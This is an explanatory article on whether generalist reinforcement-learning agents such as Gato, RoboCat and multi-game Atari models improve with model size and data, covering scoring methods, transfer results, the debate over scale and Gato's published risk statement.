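# Scaling generalist reinforcement-learning agents: evidence that capability grows with size and data, and the risks

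## What a generalist agent is and how scaling is measured

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. A generalist agent is a single neural network that performs many different tasks with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, one network might play video games, steer a simulated walker and stack blocks with a robot arm. A specialist agent handles one task or one family of tasks. The first well-known generalist was Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022.

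Much of the interest in these agents comes from language models, which have improved in a fairly regular way as developers added weights (parameters), text and computing power. Researchers have been testing whether agents improve in the same way. The result also matters for safety, because a more capable agent with a wrong goal can do more damage.

### Observation, action and reward

Every agent of this kind repeats a loop in which it receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives the next observation, often with a number called the reward. The reward defines the agent's goal, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and measures how well the agent is doing at that moment.

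A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given h, the history of what the agent has seen and done, and g, the task. Because the policy depends on the task, one policy can do many jobs. For example, the same view of a kitchen counter calls for different movements depending on whether the instruction is to make tea or wash a cup.

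In the Atari game Beam Rider, a space shooter, the observation is the image on the screen, the action is a joystick move or a button press, and the reward is the points gained. For a robot arm, the observation is usually a set of camera images, and a typical action in Zhu's account is seven numbers: six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. The reward can be very sparse. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains one policy across a fleet of robots, an attempt at a task earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a robot told to make tea gets no credit for intermediate steps such as finding the kettle.

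A policy's embodiment is the real or simulated body through which it senses and acts, and its action space is the set of outputs it can produce. A policy that outputs button presses has a different action space from one that outputs seven continuous numbers. In *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) identify this mismatch as an obstacle to sharing knowledge between tasks. Action spaces can differ even for the same robot arm, since one research group may have its policy output motor torques and another target positions for the hand.

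Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial, guided by reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a generalist, Zhu also takes the average over tasks and surroundings. A policy can therefore raise its total by improving on some tasks while it gets worse on others.

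### Where the experience comes from

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, usually by people. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the network learns without rewards to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Cloning is stable and needs no risky practice, but it has, in Zhu's words, "no explicit mechanism for improving beyond the demonstrated behavior."

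Cloning also has a problem with long tasks, because a small mistake takes the agent into a situation that the demonstrator never met, where the next mistake is more likely. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard result. If the clone makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those in its data, and the task lasts H steps, the best general guarantee on its total number of mistakes grows as H²ε. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 steps, that comes to 10 mistakes. If an expert instead labels the correct action in the situations that the learner itself reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε, or a tenth of a mistake. These are worst cases, and many clones make far fewer mistakes.

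Offline RL also learns from a fixed set of records, but the records include rewards and may show poor play. The algorithm estimates which actions led to more reward and prefers those, so it can combine parts of different recordings into behavior better than any one of them. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and learns from those records to make a soup with onions and carrots. To do better than its data, the algorithm must choose actions that differ from those in the records, but it cannot test what they would do. Many offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the records.

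Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when the extra machinery pays. Simplified, their upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy are:

- cloning: (k − 1)·H/2 + c/D
- offline RL: √(k·c/D) + k·c/D

Here D is the amount of data, H is the effective length of the task, c depends on the size of the problem, and k measures how well the records cover the best behavior, with 1 for a perfect match. The first term for cloning does not contain D, so more demonstrations from a mediocre demonstrator will not remove the shortfall. Both terms for offline RL shrink toward zero as D grows, provided that the records contain the good actions somewhere. In experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, offline RL clearly beat cloning when rewards were sparse or the data noisy.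 In theory, it has no advantage when the demonstrations are perfect and the task has no helpful structure. Results about adding data to generalist agents therefore depend heavily on the training method.

In online RL the agent produces its own data by acting, so it can discover strategies that nobody has recorded, but it needs a lot of practice. *Agent57* (2020) describes the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The slowest game took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days, with a better algorithm. In both cases a new network learned each game, so the results are 57 specialists trained by the same method. A simulator can run years of play in parallel, but a physical robot cannot, and it may break things while it explores. Many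 robot projects therefore train by imitation first and by practice afterwards.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts performance from model size, data or computing power. The usual form is

error = a·N^(−b),

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Suppose b is 0.1. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), which is about 0.79, so the larger model has about 79% of the error of the smaller one. A model a hundred times larger has 63%, and halving the error takes a model about a thousand times larger. Progress under such a law is dependable and expensive. Many published versions add a constant for error that no model can remove.

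Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOPs, and a fixed amount can go towards a larger model or more data. For a transformer, the network design behind most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, as does training one with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute, since a model that is too small cannot make full use of its data and one that is too large would be trained on too little. To find it, researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, draw a curve through the results and take its best point.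 They then repeat this with other amounts of compute and fit a power law to the best points.

Estimates of how best to divide compute between model size and data can change with more careful work, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised language-model developers to grow the model faster than the data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same pace, so a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. Zheng and colleagues argue that a scaling law is useful if it predicts the results of runs larger than those it was fitted to. That seems the right standard, since almost any smooth curve will fit a handful of past runs.

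### Why control is harder to measure than text

The web holds an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable source of data on actions. Video is plentiful, but a video of someone slicing an apple doesn't record the forces and joint angles involved, and it usually has no score for how well the task was done. Yang and colleagues call this the dataset gap. The collections they listed in 2023 included one with 5.85 billion image-text pairs and one with 7,200 demonstrations by a robot arm in toy kitchens and similar scenes. Robot datasets have grown a great deal since then, but collecting the data still requires someone to operate the robots or let them practice.

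In online RL, the training data also change with what the agent has learned. A language model in its first phase of training reads a fixed body of text, whatever it has learned so far. But an RL agent that gets better at a game reaches new levels and starts to learn from those, while one that gets stuck keeps collecting data from the same part of the game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that RL may follow different scaling laws for this reason.

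Language models share a natural measure of error, which is how badly they predict the next token, but designers make up the rewards for each control task separately. Average reward also doesn't necessarily rise smoothly with skill. An agent may improve for a long time before it first opens the door that leads to the points. Zheng and colleagues get around this problem with Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. To compare results across many tasks, researchers commonly rescale the scores.

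### Normalized scores and what an average can hide

A normalized score sets random play at 0% and a human or expert at 100%:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (expert − random).

If random play earns 20 points, an expert earns 200 and the agent earns 110, the agent's normalized score is (110 − 20)/(200 − 20), or 50%. Without subtracting the random-play score, it would be 55%, which would credit the agent for points that random play also earns.

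Averaging scores across games can hide an agent's complete failure at one of them. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, scored 454,994 points at Beam Rider according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The human score was 16,927 and the random score 364, so MuZero's normalized score was about 2,745%. At another game, Venture, it did no better than random play, which is 0%. The average of the two is over 1,370%. The capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as 100%, is only 50%. On the full set of 57 Atari games, *Agent57* reports that MuZero had the highest mean and median of the agents compared but the lowest capped mean, at 89.9%, while the agent Agent57 had a capped mean of 100%.

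The median, or middle score, can hide failures. An agent that scores 0%, 0%, 120%, 130% and 140% on five tasks has a median of 120%. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that zeros on nearly half the tasks do not affect the median. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Papers such as *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use it. It is steadier than the median, but it also discards the worst quarter of runs, which matters most to anyone worried about failures. Agarwal and colleagues also advise showing the whole distribution of scores, which is more informative for a generalist agent.

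They also found that most papers used too few runs, which matters because training the same algorithm twice can give noticeably different agents. After training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, they concluded that a reliable comparison of medians needs roughly 50 to 100 runs. Most papers had used between 3 and 10, so small differences between agents in this literature deserve some suspicion.

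### Three questions about scale

The claim that agents "improve with scale" often combines three separate questions, and an experiment that answers one may provide no evidence on the other two.

One question about scaling is whether a larger model does better on the tasks it trained on. This is the easiest to test, by training models of several sizes on the same data and comparing them. But a larger model may do better simply because it memorized more.

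Another question is whether training on additional tasks helps or hurts performance on the others. This effect of one task on another is called transfer, and it can be positive or negative. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on 12 tasks did better on those 12 than a shared model trained on all 100. Over the full 100 tasks, a bank of such narrower models, with one chosen for each task, succeeded in 40.6% of attempts, against 27.2% for the shared model, although part of that gain came from picking the best saved version and settings for each task. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. It used RL to improve a robot policy that could already attempt many tasks, and practice on more tasks improved performance across tasks. The researchers credit this largely to the critic, a network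 that estimates future reward. Both findings can be right, since interference may depend on the training method and the network's capacity. If capacity is the limit, a larger model could turn negative transfer into positive, but testing this would require an experiment that varies model size and the number of tasks together.

The remaining question is whether a larger model or more training tasks improve performance on held-out tasks, which researchers exclude from training to test generalization. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) gives an example from drone racing. Policies trained by RL on a single track in effect memorized one path through it. On an unfamiliar track, one of them turned right at the first turn, because the training track turned right there, and crashed. A generalist trained on many tracks flew a broad range of unseen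 ones at high speed.

How much such a result proves depends on how much the held-out task differs from the training tasks. A new race track is a fairly mild test for a drone that has flown many, while a new game or a robot body with different joints is a much harder one. The amount of help the agent gets also matters. In a zero-shot test, it sees no example of the new task before it acts, and in a one-shot test it sees one.

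## Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind presented Gato in May 2022 as an attempt to train an agent like a language model. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of 596 control tasks and on eight datasets of text and images, 604 tasks in all. With one set of weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It is small and dated by 2026 standards, but later agents borrowed much of its design, and it started a public argument about how far scale alone could take AI.

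The number 604 somewhat overstates the variety of the tasks. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 are levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes and puzzles. Another 110 are versions of about 30 exercises with simulated bodies, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Most of these exercises appear in four versions, one with joint readings as input, one with camera images, and two with randomly altered physics. The rest include 79 Atari games, 46 tasks in the simple grid world BabyAI, and 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World benchmark.

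### Turning everything into tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so Reed and colleagues first had to convert every kind of input and output into one.

- Text: a standard tool splits it into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images: the software cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and reads them row by row, like words on a page.
- Button presses and other discrete choices: these are already whole numbers, so they need no conversion.
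- Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques: each value goes into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, and the bin's number plus 32,000 becomes the token.

A torque of 0.5, for example, falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Some sensor readings lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, and for those the researchers first apply a compressing formula:

F(x) = sign(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1).

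A reading of 10 becomes about 0.68 and a reading of 100 about 0.91, so the bins are finer for small readings than for large ones.

Each moment of a recording then becomes a run of observation tokens, a separator and a run of action tokens, followed by the next moment. One network can handle different action spaces because the number of action tokens can vary. It produces one action token per step for a game and several, one after another, for a robot arm. The software converts these into a button press or a set of movements and sends them to the game or robot, which returns the next observation.

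The network can use only the last 1,024 tokens. An image of 64 by 80 pixels takes up 20 tokens, so a game step with one such image, a separator and one button press takes up 22. The agent therefore chooses each action based on only about the last 46 steps, or roughly three seconds of play at 15 decisions a second.

### Training by imitation

Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but only for some of the tokens. Its training minimizes the loss

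L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, b runs over the sequences in a training batch, l runs over the positions in each sequence, and p_θ is the probability that the network gave to the token s_l that actually came next. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or part of an action, and 0 if it is an image square or a sensor reading. If the network gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only about 0.11. Gato therefore learned what to do in response to observations, and had no training in predicting the observations themselves.

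Gato is trained by behavior cloning, so the formula contains no reward. The reinforcement learning took place earlier, in other networks. For most of the control tasks, DeepMind trained specialist agents by RL, such as a separate one for each Atari game, and recorded their play. Where it helped, the researchers kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's typical reward. A few datasets came from other sources, such as a scripted program that solves the BabyAI levels.

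Before Gato could learn a control task, someone had to solve it by another method. Readers noticed this at once. In the LessWrong discussion *"A Generalist Agent": New DeepMind Publication*, one commenter predicted that Gato would keep improving steadily with scale, but that most of the added intelligence would come from the new demonstrations. The commenter also expected an algorithm that experiments and plans for itself to overtake Gato eventually. Another replied that a network trained to predict actions might learn to plan along the way. Gato's results can't settle this disagreement, because the specialist agents had already found good strategies for the games and puzzles Gato did well on.

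### Prompting with a demonstration

An agent can't always tell from its observations which task it faces, and Reed and colleagues gave Gato no task label. Instead, they started a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another recording of the same specialist doing the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of an episode, which often shows the finished result. In tests, they by default gave Gato part of a successful demonstration to continue from.

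Language models can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt, and the researchers had hoped Gato could too. But a demonstration of a control task takes up many tokens, and Gato's 1,024-token context window is too short to hold much of one. Prompting alone gave no significant gain in new environments, though it did work for choosing among tasks Gato had already been trained on. For new tasks, the researchers had to fine-tune Gato, which means continuing its training on new demonstrations.

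### Why 1.2 billion parameters

DeepMind could have trained a much larger model, but it kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters because the robot needed a new command 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each decision. Even at that size, the researchers had to cut the robot version's memory to a single time step and have the network produce all the parts of an action at once. The model still exceeded the limit by about 10 milliseconds on the robot's graphics card.

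Training Gato was cheap. It took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, and a commenter on LessWrong estimated the cost at about $49,000 at list prices. The commenter also estimated that the budget of PaLM, a Google language model from the same year, would have paid for a Gato about 100 times larger, if the scaling rules for language models also applied to Gato.

Gato processed about 500 billion tokens in training, or more than 400 per parameter. Two months before Gato was published, Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended about 20 tokens per parameter for language models, in work on how to divide compute between model size and data. If a similar ratio holds for agents, Gato was far too small for the amount of training it received, and a larger model would have used the same compute better. Nobody knew whether it did hold, and a larger model would have been too slow to control the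 robot in real time anyway.

### Results on the training tasks

Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Scores are normalized so that 100% equals the score of the specialist that supplied the data. Gato averaged about 93% on BabyAI, 91% on DeepMind Lab and 87% on Meta-World, but only about 31% on the 51 standard Atari games in its training set.

An Atari score of 31% is less bad than it looks because the specialists play many of these games far better than people do. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 games, but a network of the same size and design, trained by the same method on Atari alone, did so on 44. On the other seven, the RL agents that supplied the recordings had also scored below the human average. The Atari-only network therefore reached human level only on the games where the recordings contained human-level play,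 and on all of them, as one would expect from a network trained to imitate.

Reed and colleagues interpret the gap between 23 and 44 as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, because a network of this size had to handle hundreds of other tasks as well. That is plausible, but Atari games made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so Gato may also have had too little practice on them. This comparison can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't vary the size of the network while holding the amount of Atari practice fixed.

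On a real robot, Gato did about as well as the earlier specialist at stacking a red block on a blue one, using block shapes that were absent from training. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary of the work from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Gato succeeded in about 50% of attempts and the specialist in 49%.

### The evidence on model size

The direct evidence on scale comes from comparing three networks, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The researchers trained all three on the same mixture of data and averaged each network's normalized scores over the training tasks. After the same number of tokens, the larger network always did clearly better.

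Bigger versions of Gato did better on the tasks they trained on, over a 15-fold range of sizes, but this settles only the easiest question about scale. The Decoder, a news site, reported that average performance "increases linearly with the parameters", but Reed and colleagues did not fit a line or any other formula. Three model sizes are too few to support one, because a power law with a constant for irreducible error has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through almost any three points that rise and level off.

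The larger networks also used more computing power. The comparison is therefore useful for deciding whether to train a larger network on a fixed set of data, but it doesn't show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between network size and data.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether size helps with new tasks by fine-tuning all three networks on demonstrations of simulated block stacking with unfamiliar shapes. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given success rate, and the smallest did clearly worse than the other two. The one exception was that the middle network got worse after training on a single demonstration. This is better evidence for the value of scale than the average over training tasks, because a network could not do well just by memorizing the old tasks. But the experiment covers only one kind of task, and the networks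 had already seen a lot of similar data.

### Four tasks kept out of training

Reed and colleagues measured transfer by removing four tasks from the training data, one from each of four families. For each missing task, they fine-tuned four networks on demonstrations of it and compared the results. One network had trained on everything else, one only on the same family of tasks, and one only on text and images, while the fourth started from random weights. They used the 364-million-parameter size because so many training runs would have required a lot of compute at full size.

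| Held-out task | After training on everything else | After the same family only | After text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | best result | second best | no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | best result, by a small margin | second best | worse than random weights |
| Gathering apples in order (DeepMind Lab) | close to the maximum | close to the maximum | some benefit |
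| Boxing (Atari) | no benefit | no benefit | no benefit |

Training on a wide range of other tasks helped with the pole and assembly tasks more than training on the same family did. This is positive transfer between families, although it was slight on the assembly task. Negative transfer on the assembly task appeared only in the network trained on text and images alone. Those data hardly resemble the joint positions that the task supplies as input, and a network trained on them seems to have been a worse starting point than an untrained one. But text and images did help with the apple task, probably because DeepMind Lab's scenes look more like photographs.

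On boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than all the others, including the one trained on dozens of other Atari games. The researchers suspected this was because boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. If they are right, transfer in Gato depended on whether the new task looked familiar, and it didn't help that boxing is also an Atari game.

Gato's most impressive result came from a real robot arm. In all of Gato's original robot data, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. For a new task, stacking the blue block on a green one, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations by a person steering the arm, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded in 0.5% (one of 200). That network usually moved the arm toward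 the right block but almost never managed a stable stack.

Prior training helped greatly here, but it is less clear how much of it needed to be general. In a related test with simulated stacking, the network trained only on stacking data adapted best, ahead of the one trained on everything. The benefit on the real robot may therefore have come mostly from earlier robot data, with little help from mazes, Atari and captions.

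### De Freitas, Marcus and the argument over scale

The day after DeepMind's announcement, The Next Web (2022) ran an opinion piece that compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games. It described Gato as a set of narrow models in one package, not a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence. Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind and a co-author of the Gato paper, replied on Twitter on May 14: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the thread, which The Next Web printed in full, he wrote that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He claimed that solving these problems would deliver AGI and that philosophy about symbols was unnecessary.

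The remark about symbols touched on an old dispute with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that neural networks need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, such as the rules of logic or grammar. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus replied that models had grown from millions of parameters to trillions but still made the kinds of mistakes critics had described in 1988. He argued that success on some problems was no reason to expect the same method to solve all the others, and he thought the field should borrow more from the study of human minds. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, another DeepMind researcher, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalization.

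In the transfer tests, Gato's earlier training raised its success rate on a new stacking task from 0.5% to 60%. This makes a game console a poor comparison for Gato, because storing one game on a console doesn't help its owner learn the next. The comparison fits Boxing better, since earlier training gave Gato little or no head start on that game.

De Freitas's claim goes far beyond the paper's results. Across the three model sizes, up to 1.18 billion parameters, larger models did better on familiar tasks, and the stacking tests suggest that they also adapt better to one kind of new task. Neither result bears on whether the improvement would continue up to general intelligence. Two weaknesses the paper reports, the short memory and the failure to learn new tasks from a prompt, were on his list of things to fix or close to items on it. But that list makes his claim harder to test, because if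 scale includes better memory and innovative data, almost any technical advance apart from the symbolic methods he ruled out counts in its favor.

His co-authors were more careful. *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports how two of them answered when asked whether Gato was heading toward AGI. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to forecasting the stock market, and Scott Reed called the question very hard, though he hoped the field would get there someday. In the same article, Jacob Andreas of MIT said that doing many things is different from adapting to tasks unlike those in training, which he thought was still a long way off. The four held-out tasks support his distinction, since Gato needed new demonstrations for all of them.

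In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in *Scientific American*, Marcus wrote that Gato worked well on all the tasks DeepMind reported, but rarely as well as other current systems. He was too generous about the tasks, as Gato scored less than half the expert score on well over 100 of them. He was mostly right about the other systems. Specialists usually beat Gato, sometimes by a wide margin, although it matched the earlier specialist on the real robot.

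He also pointed to three captions Gato wrote for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, one correct and two describing players who were not in the picture. He called them Gato's top three guesses, but Reed and colleagues drew the captions at random from the model's predictions, with a setting that allows some unlikely choices, and printed the first three without selection. Their order therefore doesn't show which caption the model gave the highest probability.

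Gato's mistakes in conversation, such as naming Marseille as the capital of France, are also weak evidence that a larger model would be unreliable in the same way, because Gato was smaller than GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and only about a tenth of its training data was ordinary text.

So the paper's evidence was too thin to support either man's conclusion, although Marcus's position was easier to defend because he was asking for proof that nobody had. The dispute continued, but it was no longer about Gato. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote about the generative AI industry and said that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. The industry's models have improved greatly since then, with new training methods as well as more computing power, but that progress doesn't show what a Gato 100 times larger would have done.

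### The safety statement

Reed and colleagues included a statement on risks, which was less common in papers about control than in papers about language models. Their most distinctive concern is that transfer between tasks, which researchers usually want, could cause harm if a behavior carries over to the wrong context. They give the example of fighting in an arcade game. The same weights used to play Atari boxing could also control a robot arm near people.

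The paper doesn't test whether behavior learned in a game could appear when the network controls a robot. Its results on boxing suggest that the danger was small for Gato, since little seemed to transfer between that game and other tasks. But the network's behavior depended on the prompt and recent observations, and no separate safeguard kept game behavior out of the robot. If the network mistook one context for another, it could produce a skillful action that was entirely wrong for the situation. Better transfer would make a generalist more useful, but would also give it more skills to misapply. Larger models might also be better at recognizing their context, so it isn't clear whether the risk rises or falls with scale.

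Other concerns in the statement apply to any capable machine with a body. People may trust a robot too much because it seems human, and miss a malfunction. Others may misuse it. The researchers also thought that aligning AI with human values could become harder when one agent operates through many bodies. They thought methods for reducing the harms of generalist agents were underdeveloped and needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. DeepMind had not released Gato to users, and the paper's documentation ruled out commercial use.

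### What DeepMind built next

DeepMind presented Gato's direct successor, RoboCat, in June 2023 (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023). The researchers kept Gato's architecture and its size of 1.18 billion parameters, but trained the network only on robot manipulation, with images of the finished task as goals. They also changed how it converts images into tokens, and trained it to predict future images as well as actions.

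A version of RoboCat trained on a limited set of building tasks did better than Gato on the blue-on-green test. After fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations, it succeeded in 88% of attempts, against Gato's 60%. Since the two networks were the same size, the gain must have come from the more relevant data and the changes in design. On the older red-on-blue stacking test, where Gato already did well, the full RoboCat averaged 80% and Gato 78%.

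RoboCat could also produce some of its own training data. After fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, it practiced the task about 10,000 times on average, and the researchers added recordings of these attempts to the next version's training data. The network still learned by imitation, from its own attempts as well as from experts. Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) reports that, given 500 demonstrations of each task in an unseen set, the first version succeeded in 36% of attempts and the final version, with its broader training, in 74%.

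Size still mattered for harder tasks. A RoboCat with 364 million parameters did about as well as the full model at simulated stacking, but much worse at building towers and pyramids.

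## Atari: many games learned from recorded play

Gato mostly imitated experts, so its Atari scores don't show how well an agent can learn from a mixture of good and bad play. Two 2022 papers by Google researchers studied this using the same collection of recorded games but different learning methods. One method performed better as its network grew. The other, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, had tended to perform worse with larger networks until researchers changed the network's design.

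The recordings came from DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns one game at a time. They cover its whole training, from nearly random button presses to its best play, and include the rewards. Recordings like these are still the usual starting point for agents that play many Atari games, according to *One Model for All Tasks* (2025).

### Asking for an expert's score

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 41 Atari games and held out five others. They did not filter poor play out of the 4.1 billion steps of training data, so a network trained by plain behavior cloning would copy beginners as well as experts.

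They avoided this by labeling each step with its return, the total reward the player collected from then on. A Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, learns to predict actions from the screen and the return, so it can learn which actions tend to come before high scores. Each step of a game becomes 36 image patches followed by a return, an action and a reward. The network sees four steps at a time and learns to predict everything except the images. Although the data include rewards, the training is ordinary next-token prediction, as in Gato.

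To play well, the network needs a high return to aim for. The original Decision Transformer relied on a person to choose one, but a good target for one game may be impossible in another. Lee and colleagues had the network estimate the probability P(R) of each return R from the recent frames, and then tilted those probabilities toward high returns:

weight(R) = P(R) · exp(10 · (R + 20) / 120).

The numbers 20 and 120 appear because returns range from −20 to 100. Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to a return of 10 and a 10% probability to a return of 40. The exponential factor is about 12 times larger for 40, which raises its probability to about 58%. A return that was extremely unlikely before this adjustment usually stays unlikely. At every step, the software draws a return from the new probabilities, and the network predicts what a player who earned that return would do next.

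The largest model scored 126% of human level across the 41 training games, while the play in its training data averaged 101%. These figures are interquartile means, as are the other Atari scores below unless marked as medians. The model beat a network of the same design trained by behavioral cloning on 31 of the 41 games, but specialists trained on single games still did better overall. It also failed badly at some games, which the interquartile mean does not show. At Bank Heist, it scored 5 points, compared with a human score of 753.

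Recordings of poor play helped the Decision Transformer. When Lee and colleagues kept only the top 10% of recorded episodes, behavioral cloning improved but the Decision Transformer got worse. The Decision Transformer trained on all the episodes also outperformed the cloning model trained on only the best ones.

### What happened as the networks grew

Lee and colleagues trained Decision Transformers with 10 million, 40 million and 200 million parameters, and the score rose with each increase. The largest model scored 126% in a single training run. The middle model averaged 95% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. As with Gato, three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The larger models also used more computing power. The largest trained for eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the smallest for one day.

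Larger Decision Transformers also did better on the five held-out games, after the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each game on 1% of its recordings. They beat every other method in the comparison, including a value-learning network trained from scratch on the same 1%. But that network used a different learning method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the Decision Transformer's advantage came from training on the other 41 games.

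Networks trained with value learning did not improve on the training games as they grew from about 5 million to 120 million parameters, and the larger ones did much worse after fine-tuning on new games. Lee and colleagues thought this was because the learning method became less stable in larger networks.

Their main comparison, however, changed both the learning method and the network design. The Decision Transformer was a transformer, while the value learners used Impala, an older convolutional design for processing images. Impala also did worse than the transformer when the researchers trained it to predict returns, so the network design could explain at least part of the difference.

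### Q-values and why large value networks failed

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply choose the action with the highest one. To learn them, the network compares its estimate for each recorded action with a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

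Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.95. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target.

The target depends on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favors actions whose values the network overestimates, and an agent that learns from recordings can't try those actions to correct the estimates. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty that lowers the values of unrecorded actions.

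Larger networks had often made these problems worse, and many Atari agents still used a three-layer design from 2013. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, made conservative Q-learning work at larger sizes with three changes:

- Network design: they replaced Impala with ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, and added a component that preserves information about where things are on the screen. Without that component, their largest network scored 69%; with it, 114%.
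- Loss: the network predicts a probability for each of 51 possible values instead of a single number. Q-values span different ranges in different games, which may cause the games to interfere with each other under the usual squared-error loss. The change raised the largest network's median score from 59.5% to 98.9%.
- Normalization: they rescaled the network's internal summary of each image to a fixed length. In a test on six games, this raised the largest network's median score from 80% to 98%.

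With these changes, performance rose with size up to about 80 million parameters. It also rose with size under the older squared-error loss, though scores were lower. The choice of network therefore seems to have mattered most for whether size helped, which weakens the earlier explanation that blamed value learning itself. The agent still needed the penalty on unrecorded actions. Without it, the score fell from 114% to 13.5%, and the agent did worse than random play on many games.

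### Near-expert and weaker recordings

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods on 40 games. They trained one set of networks on DQN's full history and another on only the first fifth, recorded before DQN had become very good.

| Recordings | Average play in the data | Q-learning, 80 million parameters | Decision Transformer, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's full history | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |
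| First fifth only | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |

The 2.3-point lead on the full history is too small to favor either method. The Decision Transformer's 111.8% comes from the same game scores as the 126% that Lee and colleagues reported, but leaves out one game, Road Runner, and that alone lowers the average by 14 points. Most of these results also come from only one training run each. At Amidar, a maze game, the Decision Transformer scored 1,704 with 40 million parameters and only 102 with 200 million, but one run of the larger model isn't enough to tell whether its size was responsible.

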